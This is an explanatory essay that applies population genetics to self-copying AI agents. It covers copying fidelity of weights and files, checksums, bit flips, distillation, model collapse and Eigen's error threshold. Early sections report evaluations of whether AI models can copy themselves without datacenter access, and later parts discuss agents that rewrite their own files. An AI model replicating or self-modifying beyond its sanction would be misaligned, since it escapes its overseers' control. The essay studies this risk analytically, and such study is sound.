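# How exact copying and deliberate self-modification set AI replicators apart from biological ones

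## What population genetics assumes and what an AI agent inherits

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how the inherited make-up of a population changes from one generation to the next. Ronald Fisher, Sewall Wright and J. B. S. Haldane laid its foundations around 1930, and biologists use it to calculate, for instance, how fast a useful gene spreads or how much genetic damage a population can carry. The equations contain very little chemistry. They describe things that multiply, the chance that a copy differs from its parent, and the number of copies each thing leaves, none of which is restricted to living organisms.

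Population genetics might also apply to AI agents. An AI agent is a computer program built around a language model (a neural network that produces text), with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. It consists of files, which computers routinely copy without error, and it can deliberately change its own files to do its work better. Organisms copy their genomes with random errors, and, human genetic engineers aside, no organism edits its genome because it expects the edit to help. An analyst who wants to apply a result from population genetics to self-copying agents therefore has to find out which of these two differences affects the result and how much of it still holds.

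So far the evidence that AI agents can copy themselves comes from tests. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, tested separate abilities that self-copying requires, such as obtaining resources and copying a model's weights (the stored numbers that determine how a neural network behaves). Models at the time had many of these abilities but posed no credible threat of copying themselves from start to finish. By October 2026 they were closer. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a warning published by the AI company Anthropic, found that models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence. At their past rate of progress, small models would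 reach that level by the end of 2026. Anthropic had simplified the tests and removed some security steps, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes, so self-copying would be harder outside the tests.

### Heredity, variation, selection and drift in a flask

A flask holds 100 bacteria. Half tolerate 2 units of an antibiotic and half tolerate 4, because of a single difference in their DNA. This difference is variation. A bacterium copies its DNA before it divides, so its descendants have the same tolerance, which is heredity. Someone then adds a little antibiotic. Over the next generation, the 50 less tolerant cells leave 90 descendants (1.8 each) and the 50 more tolerant cells leave 110 (2.2 each), which raises the average tolerance from 3 units to 3.1. Selection is this difference in reproduction between variants.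 Its usual measure is the selection coefficient, s, the proportional gain or loss in reproduction that a variant causes. Here s is 2.2/1.8 − 1, or about 0.22.

Without the antibiotic, both kinds reproduce equally well, but their proportions can still change by chance. Suppose a technician starts a fresh flask with ten cells picked at random from a large, evenly mixed culture. The chance of getting exactly five of each kind is about 25 percent, so in about three flasks out of four, one kind starts out more common. This is genetic drift, which the Encyclopedia of Biodiversity (2001) defines as evolutionary change through random sampling in a finite population. Drift is weaker in larger populations. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is 16 percentage points with ten founding cells and 1.6 points with a thousand. If a variant has a small enough effect on reproduction, drift determines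 whether it spreads or disappears.

New variants come from mutations, which are errors in copying. The mutation rate is the expected number of errors per copy. Geneticists write it as u for a single position in the inherited text and U for the whole text. A genome of one million letters with a u of one in a billion has a U of 0.001, so about one copy in a thousand contains an error.

The standard theory also assumes that a mutation's usefulness does not affect its chance of arising. For example, an antibiotic does not specifically raise the rate of mutations that make bacteria resistant to it. Mutation rates can still vary, since some positions in DNA mutate more readily than others, and a cell under stress may make more errors of every kind. Under this assumption, only selection fits organisms to their surroundings, so a biologist who sees a population becoming steadily better at something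 can usually conclude that selection is the cause.

### What passes from an agent to its copy

The DNA in the flask is an example of a replicator, which is anything that is copied and passes its features to the copies. Richard Dawkins introduced the word as a generalization of "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) explains that he argued evolution by natural selection requires replicators, whereas other accounts require only reproduction. Dawkins used the term "vehicle" for something that replicators produce and that helps them multiply by interacting with the environment. The bacterium is the vehicle of its DNA. For an AI agent, the running program is the vehicle and the files are the replicators. There are five kinds of file to consider.

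| Inherited part | What it is | How it comes to differ from the parent's | Likeness to a genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained network | Fine-tuning, meaning further training that changes some or all of them | Close |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights that adjusts a model whose own weights stay fixed | Training a new adapter or swapping in another | Close; comparable to a plasmid, the small ring of DNA that bacteria carry besides their chromosome and can trade |
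| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model reads before anything else | Rewriting, by a person or by the agent | Partial |
| Memory files | Notes that the agent keeps on its past work | Everyday use | Weak |
| Scaffold code | The program that connects the model to its tools | Reprogramming and updates | Partial; often closer to environment |

The prompt, memory files, code and tools form the scaffold, which is everything around a model that makes it an agent.

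These parts differ greatly in size. The essay *personality self replicators*, which is about agents whose character is stored in a few text files, puts those files at about 50 kilobytes. It puts the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters at about a terabyte, twenty million times as much. For comparison, the 4.6 million letters in the genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* would fit into a little over one megabyte.

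An agent's weights are the part of it that most resembles a genome. They are a long digital text, most of the agent's abilities depend on them, and the machinery that copies them works the same way whatever they contain. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, stresses this last property in DNA, which is copied by molecules that work the same way whether or not the cell will ever use the sequence. The agent's text files share that property, but they are short and readable, and both people and agents can edit them with a particular result in mind, which is hard to do with a single weight among billions.

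Memory files fit the biological model worst. With marginal exceptions, a bacterium's or a dog's experiences do not change the DNA sequence its offspring inherit. An agent's notes on yesterday's work, however, pass directly to today's copy, and fine-tuning on the agent's own experience changes the weights that later copies inherit. The inheritance of acquired characteristics, which biologists long ago gave up as a general account of evolution, is therefore an ordinary design feature of AI agents.

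What an agent inherits also depends on where its weights are. Many agents have no weights of their own and send each request to a model that a company runs. A copy of such an agent inherits the text files and uses the same remote model, much as a virus uses the machinery of its host cell, so the model is part of the environment. If the company replaces the model, every agent in the population changes at once, even though nothing they inherited has changed. A reader of *personality self replicators* commented that such an agent can change its prompt at will but probably cannot do much useful fine-tuning, because it depends on a frontier model that somebody else holds.

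A new agent can also have one parent's memory, another's prompt and a third party's model, so the assumption of one parent per copy, which suits bacteria, may not suit agents. An analyst therefore has to specify which file is the replicator before estimating U or s.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) sorts the ways a language model could reproduce by what the offspring inherits and where variation enters. A model that copies its weight file passes on the weights without variation, and Hintze concludes that it replicates but cannot evolve. A model that copied its weights and then fine-tuned the copy on an inherited collection of texts would pass on both, and variation would enter through the texts. Hintze describes this second case but does not test it. The conclusion that a model copying its weights cannot evolve is sound for the weight file alone, but it does not extend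 to a whole agent, because two agents with identical weights can have different memory files, which their copies will inherit.

### The Price equation

To compare exact copying with deliberate change one needs an account of evolution that takes neither for granted. George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, supplied one around 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

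Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable feature, such as tolerance to a drug or an agent's score on a task, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from parents to offspring. A parent's fitness, w, is the number of its offspring divided by the average number. Δz is the difference between a parent's value and the average value of its offspring. Cov is covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and E is the average over all parents.

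The change in the average value of z is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. The selection term is large when parents with high values of z leave more offspring. The transmission term is the average difference in z between offspring and their parents, weighted toward parents with many offspring.

The derivation takes two lines. Let parent i make up a share qᵢ of the population. Its offspring then make up a share qᵢwᵢ of the next generation and have the value zᵢ + Δzᵢ, so the change in the average is

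Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − Σ qᵢzᵢ) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

and the bracket is the covariance of w and z, because w averages 1. In the flask the two kinds of bacteria have fitnesses of 0.9 and 1.1, and the bracket comes to 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.1 × 4 − 3 = 0.1, the increase in tolerance found earlier.

Gardner points out that the equation follows from definitions alone, without any biological assumptions. It therefore also applies to non-biological collections of things, but it can't be used alone to make predictions. That requires an added assumption about one of its terms. Some critics call the equation empty, but it is useful for bookkeeping because it separates how much of a change came from selection and how much from everything else.

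Biologists usually add the assumption that the transmission term is zero. Nettle's reasons are that DNA copying is faithful, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction is fair, and mutation is random with respect to function, so the few changes have no common direction. However, most mutations that affect fitness lower it, as Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, so the term is slightly negative when z is fitness. Much of the work in population genetics on the decay of populations concerns this small negative term.

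Exact copying also makes the term zero, because there are no changes to cancel out. The whole change in the average then equals the selection term. Harris shows that without mutation, average fitness still rises until only the fittest of the original variants remain. If the bacteria in the flask copied their DNA perfectly and kept their rates of reproduction, the stronger kind would make up 99 percent of the population after 23 generations, and the average tolerance would eventually settle at 4 units. Hintze's claim that perfect copiers do not evolve is therefore true only in the long run, once selection has used up the initial variation.

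Directed variation means heritable change that someone, possibly the agent itself, makes because they expect it to help. It can make the transmission term large and positive. The first row of the following table continues the flask example, with a small allowance for harmful errors. The other rows describe a made-up population of agents. Half of them score 2 on some task and half score 4, and they have the same fitnesses as the bacteria except where noted.

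| Case | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria with slightly harmful copying errors | +0.10 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Agents, exact copying | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Agents, each copy improved by 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| The same improvement, all agents reproducing equally | 0 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Agents, mistaken changes that cost 0.3 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

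In the third row five-sixths of the progress has nothing to do with selection, and in the fourth there is no selection at all. (Whether such a population still evolves by natural selection is a matter of dispute.)

Nettle ran simulations of this kind for human culture, where people also alter what they learn in consistent directions. The simulations followed 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers of the previous generation. In the first run, selection favoured simplicity because singers with simple songs attracted more learners. In the second, there was no selection, and learners chose their teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In the third, selection favoured complexity because singers with complicated songs attracted more learners, but the learners again simplified. Songs became simpler in all three runs, and the curves look almost identical,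 so somebody who saw only the curves could not tell which force had been at work. The simulations show what is possible and do not measure any real culture, but the same arithmetic applies to agents that revise their own files.

The last row of the table shows that an intended improvement may not be one. Harris replaces the random mutation of the standard model with a branching tree, in which each AI designs its successors and no design recurs. Without further assumptions, fitness in this model need not rise and can even fall towards zero. Harris's simplest example is an unbranched line of designs, each worse than the one before. This is an extreme case, and Harris finds it counter-intuitive that an AI would design worse successors, but the mathematics allows it.

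### Holds, lapses, fails

A result from population genetics *holds* for AI agents if its assumptions are true of them and the effect it predicts still occurs. It *lapses* if its equation remains true but the effect shrinks to zero. It *fails* if one of its assumptions is false.

Genetic drift also applies to AI agents, at least in its basic form. If a power cut eliminates a random half of a small population, the proportions of the variants shift by chance, as they did among the ten bacteria, whether the variants arose by accident or by design.

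Exact copying can make a result of population genetics lapse, meaning that the result stays true but stops mattering. Harmful mutations, for example, lower a population's average fitness. In a large population at equilibrium, the standard result is that average fitness is e^(−U) times that of an undamaged member, where U counts only harmful errors. Average fitness is therefore 37 percent of the maximum when U is 1, 99.9 percent when U is 0.001, and 100 percent when U is zero. Exact copying changes the value of U but not the formula, which, given the right value, correctly predicts no loss of fitness worth worrying about.

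Directed variation violates an assumption of population genetics, and adjusting parameters cannot fix that. Suppose a biologist sees the average score rise by 0.6 in one generation and attributes the whole rise to selection, because transmission effects are negligible in organisms. For the agents in the third row of the table, this estimate of selection is six times too high. Changing U would not correct it, because U measures how often changes occur, and the error comes from how well those changes are aimed. The biologist needs a different model that describes how the agents choose their changes.

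The two verdicts therefore call for different checks. For a lapsed result, the check is to monitor the error rate, because if copying becomes inexact again, the old equation immediately applies with the new rate. For a failed result, the check is whether deliberate changes help more often than blind ones would. If they don't, the old assumption is close enough to the truth that the result may still serve as an approximation.

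An agent can copy one part of itself exactly and deliberately change another, so some predictions of population genetics may not apply to it while others are wrong. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that can update their parameters, revise their prompts or change how they solve problems, though a system need not do all three. Suppose a population of agents shares one frozen set of weights while each agent rewrites its own prompt. Predictions about the build-up of copying errors don't apply to the weights, because they never change, and predictions that assume undirected mutation are wrong for the prompts, because the agents revise them deliberately.

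## Measuring how exactly an AI agent is copied

The effect of copying errors on a population of agents depends on U, the expected number of errors per copy. To estimate U, an analyst lists the parts that pass to the copy, counts the bits in each part, finds the error rate of the channel that carries them, and checks whether anything compares the finished copy with the original. Each part needs its own estimate because an agent may pass on its weights as a file but its memory as a summary.

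For a text of n bits and a channel that makes u errors per bit,

U = n × u

Copy fidelity is the chance that a copy contains no errors. If errors occur independently, it is about e^(−U), where U is the average number of errors per copy. A U of 0.01 means that 99 percent of copies are exact, and a U of 1 means that 37 percent are. Comparing the copy with the original can lower U by dozens of orders of magnitude.

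### Errors per copy in living things

RNA viruses that burst their host cells make about one error per copy, and retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, make about 0.1, according to *Rates of spontaneous mutation* (1998), a review by the geneticist John Drake and three colleagues. Microbes with DNA make about one error in 300 copies. Complex organisms make between 0.1 and 100 errors per generation. A human child has roughly 70 new single-letter DNA changes, which built up over many cell divisions in both parents.

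The figure for DNA microbes is known as Drake's rule. In *A constant rate of spontaneous mutation in DNA-based microbes* (1991), Drake compared viruses, a bacterium, a yeast and a mould whose genomes differ in length about 6,500-fold. Their error rates per letter differ about 16,000-fold, but longer genomes have lower rates, so errors per genome differ only about 2.5-fold, around a mean of 0.0033. For *E. coli*, BioNumbers, a Harvard database of biological measurements, lists Drake's rate of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter. Over 4.6 million letters, that gives 0.0025 errors per genome (U).

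Later studies sequenced whole genomes and mostly found lower rates. *The properties of spontaneous mutations in the opportunistic pathogen Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2016) reports 0.0005 errors per genome for that bacterium and lists estimates from 0.0004 to 0.0034 for two others. Drake's rule is therefore accurate to within about a factor of ten.

Cells also check their copies. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* (2010) describes how the copying enzyme selects the matching letter and proofreads it, and how other enzymes then correct mistakes in the finished strand. Together these steps leave between one mistake per million letters and one per ten billion. In the *Pseudomonas* study, U is about 270 times higher in mutant bacteria that lack the last step, mismatch repair. The same study's figures for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* imply increases of about 140-fold and 26-fold.

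### The arithmetic for a weight file

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. Suppose that the channel makes 10⁻¹⁵ undetected errors per bit. The expected number of errors per copy, U, is then 0.008, so about one copy in 125 contains an error, which is close to a microbe's rate. The channel makes about 500,000 times fewer errors per position than *E. coli* does, but the model has nearly two million times as many positions as the *E. coli* genome.

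In microbes, the error rate per letter falls as the genome gets longer, a pattern known as Drake's rule. A computer's error rate depends on its equipment, not on the length of the file, so an agent's U grows in proportion to its size. At the same assumed rate, U is 0.00024 for a model with 30 billion 8-bit weights and 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ for 50 kilobytes of text files.

Measured error rates can be much higher than the assumed 10⁻¹⁵. Research laboratories move large data sets with a service called Globus, which checks files on arrival. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (Zheng, Kordas and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 4.8 million transfers between 2014 and 2018 that found one failed check per 1.26 terabytes. That is one failure per 10¹³ bits, a hundred times the assumed rate. Without the check, a trillion-weight model would have a U of about 0.8, and 45 percent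 of copies would be exact.

This estimate is probably too pessimistic. The check could not distinguish a corrupted file from one that somebody changed during the transfer, so some of the failures it counted may not have been copying errors. Zheng and colleagues also note that failures often come in bursts from faulty equipment. When errors cluster in a few bad copies, the share of perfect copies is higher than e^(−U).

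Errors can reach the file because TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, checks each packet of data with a weak 16-bit checksum. According to *Fast End-to-End Integrity Verification for High-Speed File Transfers* (2018), the checksum misses an error once in 16 million to 10 billion packets. A terabyte fills about 670 million packets of the usual 1,500 bytes, so between 0.07 and 42 errors would go undetected per one-terabyte copy. The Globus figure lies within that range.

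### Why a checksum makes the copy exact

A checksum is a short number that a program computes from a whole file, and almost any change to the file changes the number. The sender and the receiver each compute it, and if the results differ, the transfer starts again. Shannigrahi and Partridge, in *Big Data, Transmission Errors, and the Internet* (2023), expect a good x-bit checksum to miss a random error at most once in 2ˣ cases. They combine this with the finding that one Globus transfer in 121 arrived with a mismatch. With a 32-bit checksum, about one transfer in 520 billion would deliver a wrong file that passes the check.

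With a 256-bit hash, a common length today, an altered file passes the check with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. If a population made a billion verified copies every second for the age of the universe, the chance that any of them contained an undetected copying error would be below 10⁻⁵⁰.

| What is copied | Length | U | Share of exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA virus that bursts its host cell | about 10⁴ letters | 1 | 37% |
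| Retrovirus | about 10⁴ letters | 0.1 | 90% |
| DNA microbe, by Drake's rule | 6 × 10³ to 4 × 10⁷ letters | 0.0033 | 99.7% |
| Human, per generation | 6 × 10⁹ letters | about 70 | practically none |
| A trillion 8-bit weights, assumed error rate | 8 × 10¹² bits | 0.008 | 99.2% |
| The same weights, Globus failure rate, no check | 8 × 10¹² bits | 0.8 | 45% |
| The same weights with a 256-bit checksum | 8 × 10¹² bits | about 10⁻⁷⁷ | practically all |

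(The shares assume independent errors.)

The last three rows describe the same file. Better cables and disks could move it from the sixth row to the fifth, but only verification reduces U to practically zero. An analyst therefore learns more by finding out whether copies are checked than by precisely estimating the hardware's error rate. Globus checks by default, and Zheng and colleagues believe users rarely turn this off. Ordinary copy commands usually do not compare the two files afterwards.

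What a checksum can detect also depends on which file it was computed from. If a parent's weights are already corrupted on disk, a checksum computed from them will match an exact copy, and the corruption will go unnoticed. A checksum that the developer published with the original model would reveal the corruption, however many generations later.

A checksum can't detect errors introduced during fine-tuning, because there is no original to compare the result with. Fine-tuning loads the weights into a computer's memory, changes them and saves the result, and errors in memory can alter bits along the way. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives typical rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ per bit for the error-correcting memory in data centres. At those rates, 8 to 80 bits of a trillion-weight model would be wrong, and if the program saved them, they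 would pass to every later copy along with the deliberate changes.

### What a flipped bit does to a model

Predicting how a population decays requires counting only the harmful errors, and most flipped bits do little harm. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent (which sets the scale) and ten for the digits. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.01 changes its value by less than a tenth of a percent, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 655.

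Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights and tested them on 13 tasks. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini averaged 65.5 percent without a fault and 64.0 percent with one random flip in a stored weight. Two flips in the same weight lowered the average to 61.9 percent. These averages combine many flips, most of which changed little.

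Flipping the highest exponent bit caused the worst cases. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it cut Phi's accuracy to 62.8 percent, while flipping any other bit left accuracy at 80 percent or higher. Huang and colleagues tested values that the model computes as it runs, so applying their result to stored weights is an extrapolation, though the findings in *LM-Fix* (2025) are consistent with it. The few flips that the LM-Fix error detector missed were mostly in the lowest bits and made no meaningful difference to how well the models predicted text. If only flips in the highest exponent bit did harm, one error in sixteen would matter. For a trillion 16-bit weights and an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵, that would reduce U from 0.016 to 0.001.

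The number format also matters. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on a model with 125 million weights, stored as 8-bit whole numbers. In each trial, researchers flipped 0.03 percent of the weight bits, or roughly 200,000. The model still predicted text almost as well as before in most trials, but it failed badly in 26, and the researchers found that a single flip could be enough to reproduce such a failure.

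Wen and colleagues found that models with 1 to 8 billion weights were much less tolerant of flipped bits. In their programming tests, most output was garbled once more than one bit in a billion had flipped, which is about 110 bits for 7 billion 16-bit weights. The number format probably explains much of the contrast, since a flipped bit cannot turn an 8-bit whole number into an enormous value. Huang and colleagues also rank whole numbers as the most robust format and bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a larger exponent, as the least robust.

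Wen and colleagues found that most failures at low error rates were fluent answers with faulty reasoning. As the rate rose in the mathematics tests, the models also began to switch languages or stop halfway, and their output turned into nonsense only at high rates. A damaged copy can therefore seem normal in conversation, and its errors may show only in tests of reasoning.

### Lower-precision copies and summaries

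Some ways of copying an agent change it even when every bit is transmitted correctly. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits, for instance from 16 to 8 or 4, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This changes nearly every weight slightly, so an error count would run to billions and be a poor measure of how well the copy works. Testing the copy's abilities is more useful. When Huang and colleagues switched one type of layer in Phi to 8-bit arithmetic, its score on a science test fell from 85.2 to 84.4 percent. Rounding the whole model, or rounding to fewer bits, could lower the score more.

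Rounding also differs from mutation because the same procedure gives the same result every time. The lost digits cannot be recovered from the rounded file, but the loss occurs only once, at the conversion, and later copies of that file can be exact. In the Price equation, this loss appears as a single negative transmission term followed by zeros. Rounding creates variation only if agents round their weights in different ways.

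When an agent passes on its memory as a summary, and each copy summarizes that summary for its own copy, facts can be lost in every generation. If each summary kept any given fact with a probability of 0.9, a figure chosen for illustration, about 35 percent of the facts would remain after ten generations. The summarizing model may also introduce mistakes, or favour some subjects over others, which would give the changes a common direction. A checksum can't measure how much was lost or changed, because a summary is supposed to differ from its source, so the analyst has to ask parent and copy the same questions and compare the answers. An agent that passes on the memory file itself avoids the problem, as long as the file does not become too long to use.

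### Teaching a new model from the old one's output

An agent that cannot access its own weight file could in principle train a new model on text that it generates. Hintze tested how much of the parent this process preserves. The parent was Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. Hintze had fine-tuned it to recite a 14-kilobyte program that contains the instructions for making a child, which he calls its genome. The child had the same architecture but started with random weights. It trained on text that the parent generated, learning to match the probability that the parent gave to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At regular intervals it also trained on the genome.

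Hintze tested children taught on 25 million to 2 billion tokens. The parent's developers had trained it on about 36 trillion, 18,000 times the largest of these amounts. The main measure was recovery, the share of the parent's margin over guessing that the child attains:

recovery = (child's accuracy − chance) / (parent's accuracy − chance)

If guessing gives 25 percent on a test, the parent scores 65 and the child 39, recovery is 14/40, or 0.35.

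Average recovery across seven standard tests rose from zero to 0.36 at 2 billion tokens. Recovery varied widely between tests, from 0.78 on science questions that came with a helpful passage to zero on a harder science test, where the parent scored only 14 points above chance. The child answered 28 of 100 factual questions, compared with 79 for the parent. On easy programming tasks, the child passed 39 percent of its attempts, compared with 81 percent for the parent. It passed none of its attempts at the hard tasks.

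It is unclear how much adding more text would help. The best-fitting curve levels off at a recovery of 0.41 ± 0.09, but a straight line fits the results as well, so the levelling-off may not be real. The distance between the child's and the parent's predictions gives stronger evidence of a limit, because it approaches a floor above zero, though the height of that floor depends on which children the fit includes.

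The genome was copied much more accurately. The 2-billion-token child produced 16 copies, a small sample, of which 13 worked and 11 were exact. That copy fidelity of 0.69 corresponds to a U of about 0.4 if errors are independent. Hintze reasonably describes this as almost perfect copying, since it means about one error in 40,000 characters, but this U is more than a hundred times Drake's figure and falls between that of a retrovirus and those of RNA viruses that burst their host cells. The child had practised this short text repeatedly but had seen the parent's knowledge only in random samples.

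Hintze measured a single generation in detail. One grandchild, taught on only 100 million tokens, produced no working genomes, and neither did a first-generation child taught on the same amount. Making the child taught on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a data-centre chip, so an agent that can copy its weight file has little reason to teach a successor this way.

### Model collapse

In Hintze's experiment, the child kept half of the facts that the parent was surest of but only a quarter of the rest, and it agreed with the parent less on texts unlike those that the parent generates unprompted. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described how such losses build up over generations, a process called model collapse. Models trained on the output of earlier models first lose the rare parts of what their ancestors learned, and eventually their output becomes narrow and unreliable.

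Sampling is part of the cause. If a fact appears in one generated text in a million, a corpus of a million texts has about a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of missing it. A child that learns only from that corpus cannot recover the fact, and neither can its descendants. This is genetic drift, with texts in place of organisms and corpus size in place of population size. In the simplest model of drift, a population of N loses on average 1/N of its diversity per generation, so larger corpora slow the loss but do not stop it.

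The other part is a bias in a particular direction. As Hintze notes, earlier research found that chains of learners drift towards whatever the learner finds easy, and language models amplify their own biases in a similar way. Nettle's simulated singers, who simplified every song they learned, showed the same drift. A larger corpus does not remove this bias, which belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation.

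Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed, also in 2024, that models can avoid collapse if each generation's output is added to the original data. The error then stays bounded, whereas it keeps growing if each generation's output replaces the previous training data. In the simple statistical model they analysed, replacement adds one unit of error per generation, so ten generations add ten units. When the data accumulate, generation i adds at most 1/i² units, because its output is a shrinking share of the whole. Ten generations then add at most 1.55 units, and the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

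Hintze expects a lineage of self-copying models to collapse because it would have no real data to add. That holds for a lineage with no outside data, but an agent with internet access could collect human writing, and one that had kept a verified copy of its ancestor's training data would not depend on text generated by its parent. The analyst therefore has to find out what the new model is trained on besides its parent's output.

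### Differences that copies do not inherit

Two agents with identical files can still behave differently. A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes. Suppose that at every step it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Two exact copies then pick the same token 82 percent of the time, and the chance that they write the same 100 tokens is about two in a billion.

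Hardware faults during a run have a similar effect. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026), one simulated fault in the chip led to abnormal behaviour in 21.7 percent of runs, and eight faults did so in 85.6 percent. These faults do not change the stored weights, so they do not count towards U.

The Price equation shows that selection on such differences does not improve the next generation, although an analyst who mistook them for heritable differences would expect it to. Suppose that all the agents in a population are exact copies, but that, purely by luck, half score 2 on a task and half score 4, with the respective fitnesses of 0.9 and 1.1 used earlier. The selection term is +0.10, as it was for the bacteria. However, the offspring of both groups score 3 on average, so the transmission term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.1 × (−1), or −0.10. The two terms cancel, and the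 average score stays at 3.

Comparing checksums of all the inherited files shows whether a difference between agents can be hereditary. If every file matches, the difference comes from chance, the hardware or the agents' circumstances. It can still become hereditary later if an agent saves a lucky answer to its memory file or trains on it, because the agent's next copy will inherit the change.

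## Checking whether an error threshold applies

Copying errors damage some members of a population in every generation, and selection removes those members. If errors are too frequent, selection cannot remove damaged members fast enough, and the best sequence disappears even though it reproduces faster than any other. The mutation rate at which this begins is the error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen derived in 1971. To check whether the threshold applies to a population of agents, an analyst needs U and the reproductive advantage that copying errors would destroy.

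### Eigen's condition

Suppose that one sequence in a population is the best. It leaves σ times as many offspring as any other sequence, and all the others reproduce equally well. It has L sites, and copying changes each of them with probability u. An offspring is then an exact copy with probability

Q = (1 − u)^L

Let x be the best sequence's share of the population. If every other sequence leaves one offspring, the population leaves σx + (1 − x) offspring per member, of which σQx are exact copies of the best sequence. Its share in the next generation is

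x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x)

This ignores the very small chance that an error turns a damaged copy back into the best sequence. At equilibrium x′ equals x, so the denominator must equal σQ, and therefore

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

The share is above zero only if σQ > 1, or σ(1 − u)^L > 1. In words, the best sequence must leave more exact copies of itself than a competitor leaves offspring. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so taking logarithms gives a limit on length:

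L < ln σ / u

Because U = L × u, the condition can also be written as U < ln σ. With σ = 2 and u = 10⁻⁴, the limit on L is about 6,900 sites.

| Length L | Chance of an exact copy, Q | Equilibrium share of the best sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 81% |
| 5,000 | 0.607 | 21% |
| 6,500 | 0.522 | 4% |
| 7,000 | 0.497 | 0 |

At 5,000 sites, nearly four-fifths of the population are already damaged copies. Eigen and Peter Schuster called such a mixture a quasispecies. At 7,000 sites, σQ is 0.993, so once the best sequence is rare, its share shrinks by 0.7 percent per generation and halves about every 100 generations. Biologists call this loss an error catastrophe, but Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) point out in *Quasispecies Made Simple* that the best sequence's equilibrium share declines gradually as the mutation rate rises towards the threshold.

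The longest sustainable sequence grows only with the logarithm of the advantage σ, so more accurate copying lengthens it far more than stronger selection does. Raising σ from 2 to 10 lengthens it from 6,900 sites to 23,000, whereas cutting the copying error rate u tenfold, with σ still at 2, lengthens it to 69,000.

### Eigen's paradox

Eigen's result created a problem for theories of the origin of life. Cells need enzymes to copy their genomes accurately, and it takes a long genome to encode those enzymes. But without the enzymes, copying is too inaccurate to maintain a long genome. *RNA World Modeling* (2022) cites an estimate by the biologist John Maynard Smith that copying with 99 percent accuracy per letter could sustain an RNA molecule of about 100 letters. That corresponds to an advantage σ of about 2.7.

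Until recently, the RNA molecules that laboratories had developed to copy other RNA had 150 to 300 letters, well above that estimate. Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026), in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, found one with only 45. RNA is copied by making a complementary strand, which is then the template for a new original. The molecule can make both strands, though in separate reactions and with a yield of about 0.2 percent in 72 days. Its accuracy on the complementary strand is 94.1 percent per letter, and 10.9 percent of the full-length strands were perfect. With so few perfect strands, the molecule would need a ninefold advantage over its damaged copies to persist, even before counting errors in the second strand. Its advantage might be large, since most changes to its sequence harm it, but the result reduces the paradox without solving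 it.

*Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* (2020) sorts the proposed solutions into two families. In one, length and accuracy increase together in small steps. In the other, several short replicators coexist and collectively hold information that none could hold alone.

Bull and colleagues wrote in 2005 that nobody had yet demonstrated an error threshold experimentally and that RNA molecules in the laboratory offered the best hope. Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, came close to demonstrating one. They used two RNA copiers to reproduce the hammerhead, a small RNA molecule that cuts RNA and has 12 essential letters. Over a full cycle of copying, one copier was 81.4 percent accurate per letter and the other 89.1 percent. The experiment ran for eight rounds, and only hammerheads that could still cut went on to the next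 round. With the less accurate copier, most molecules had more than ten changes by the sixth round, and cutting activity had almost vanished by the eighth. Activity lasted with the more accurate copier, and the hammerheads became easier to copy.

Eigen's condition gives a rough idea of why. If only the 12 essential letters matter, a working hammerhead needs a twelvefold advantage at the lower accuracy (1/0.814¹²) but only a fourfold one at the higher. Accuracy is the most likely explanation for the loss, but the two copiers also worked at different magnesium concentrations and had different yields.

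### Limits of the single-peak model

Biologists picture the possible sequences as a landscape in which height stands for fitness. Eigen's formula describes a single peak on a plain, where the first error removes the whole advantage and additional errors have no further effect. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) compares this peak with a slope on which each error lowers the growth rate by the same amount. On the slope, a rising mutation rate moves the population gradually to lower fitness, with no sharp transition.

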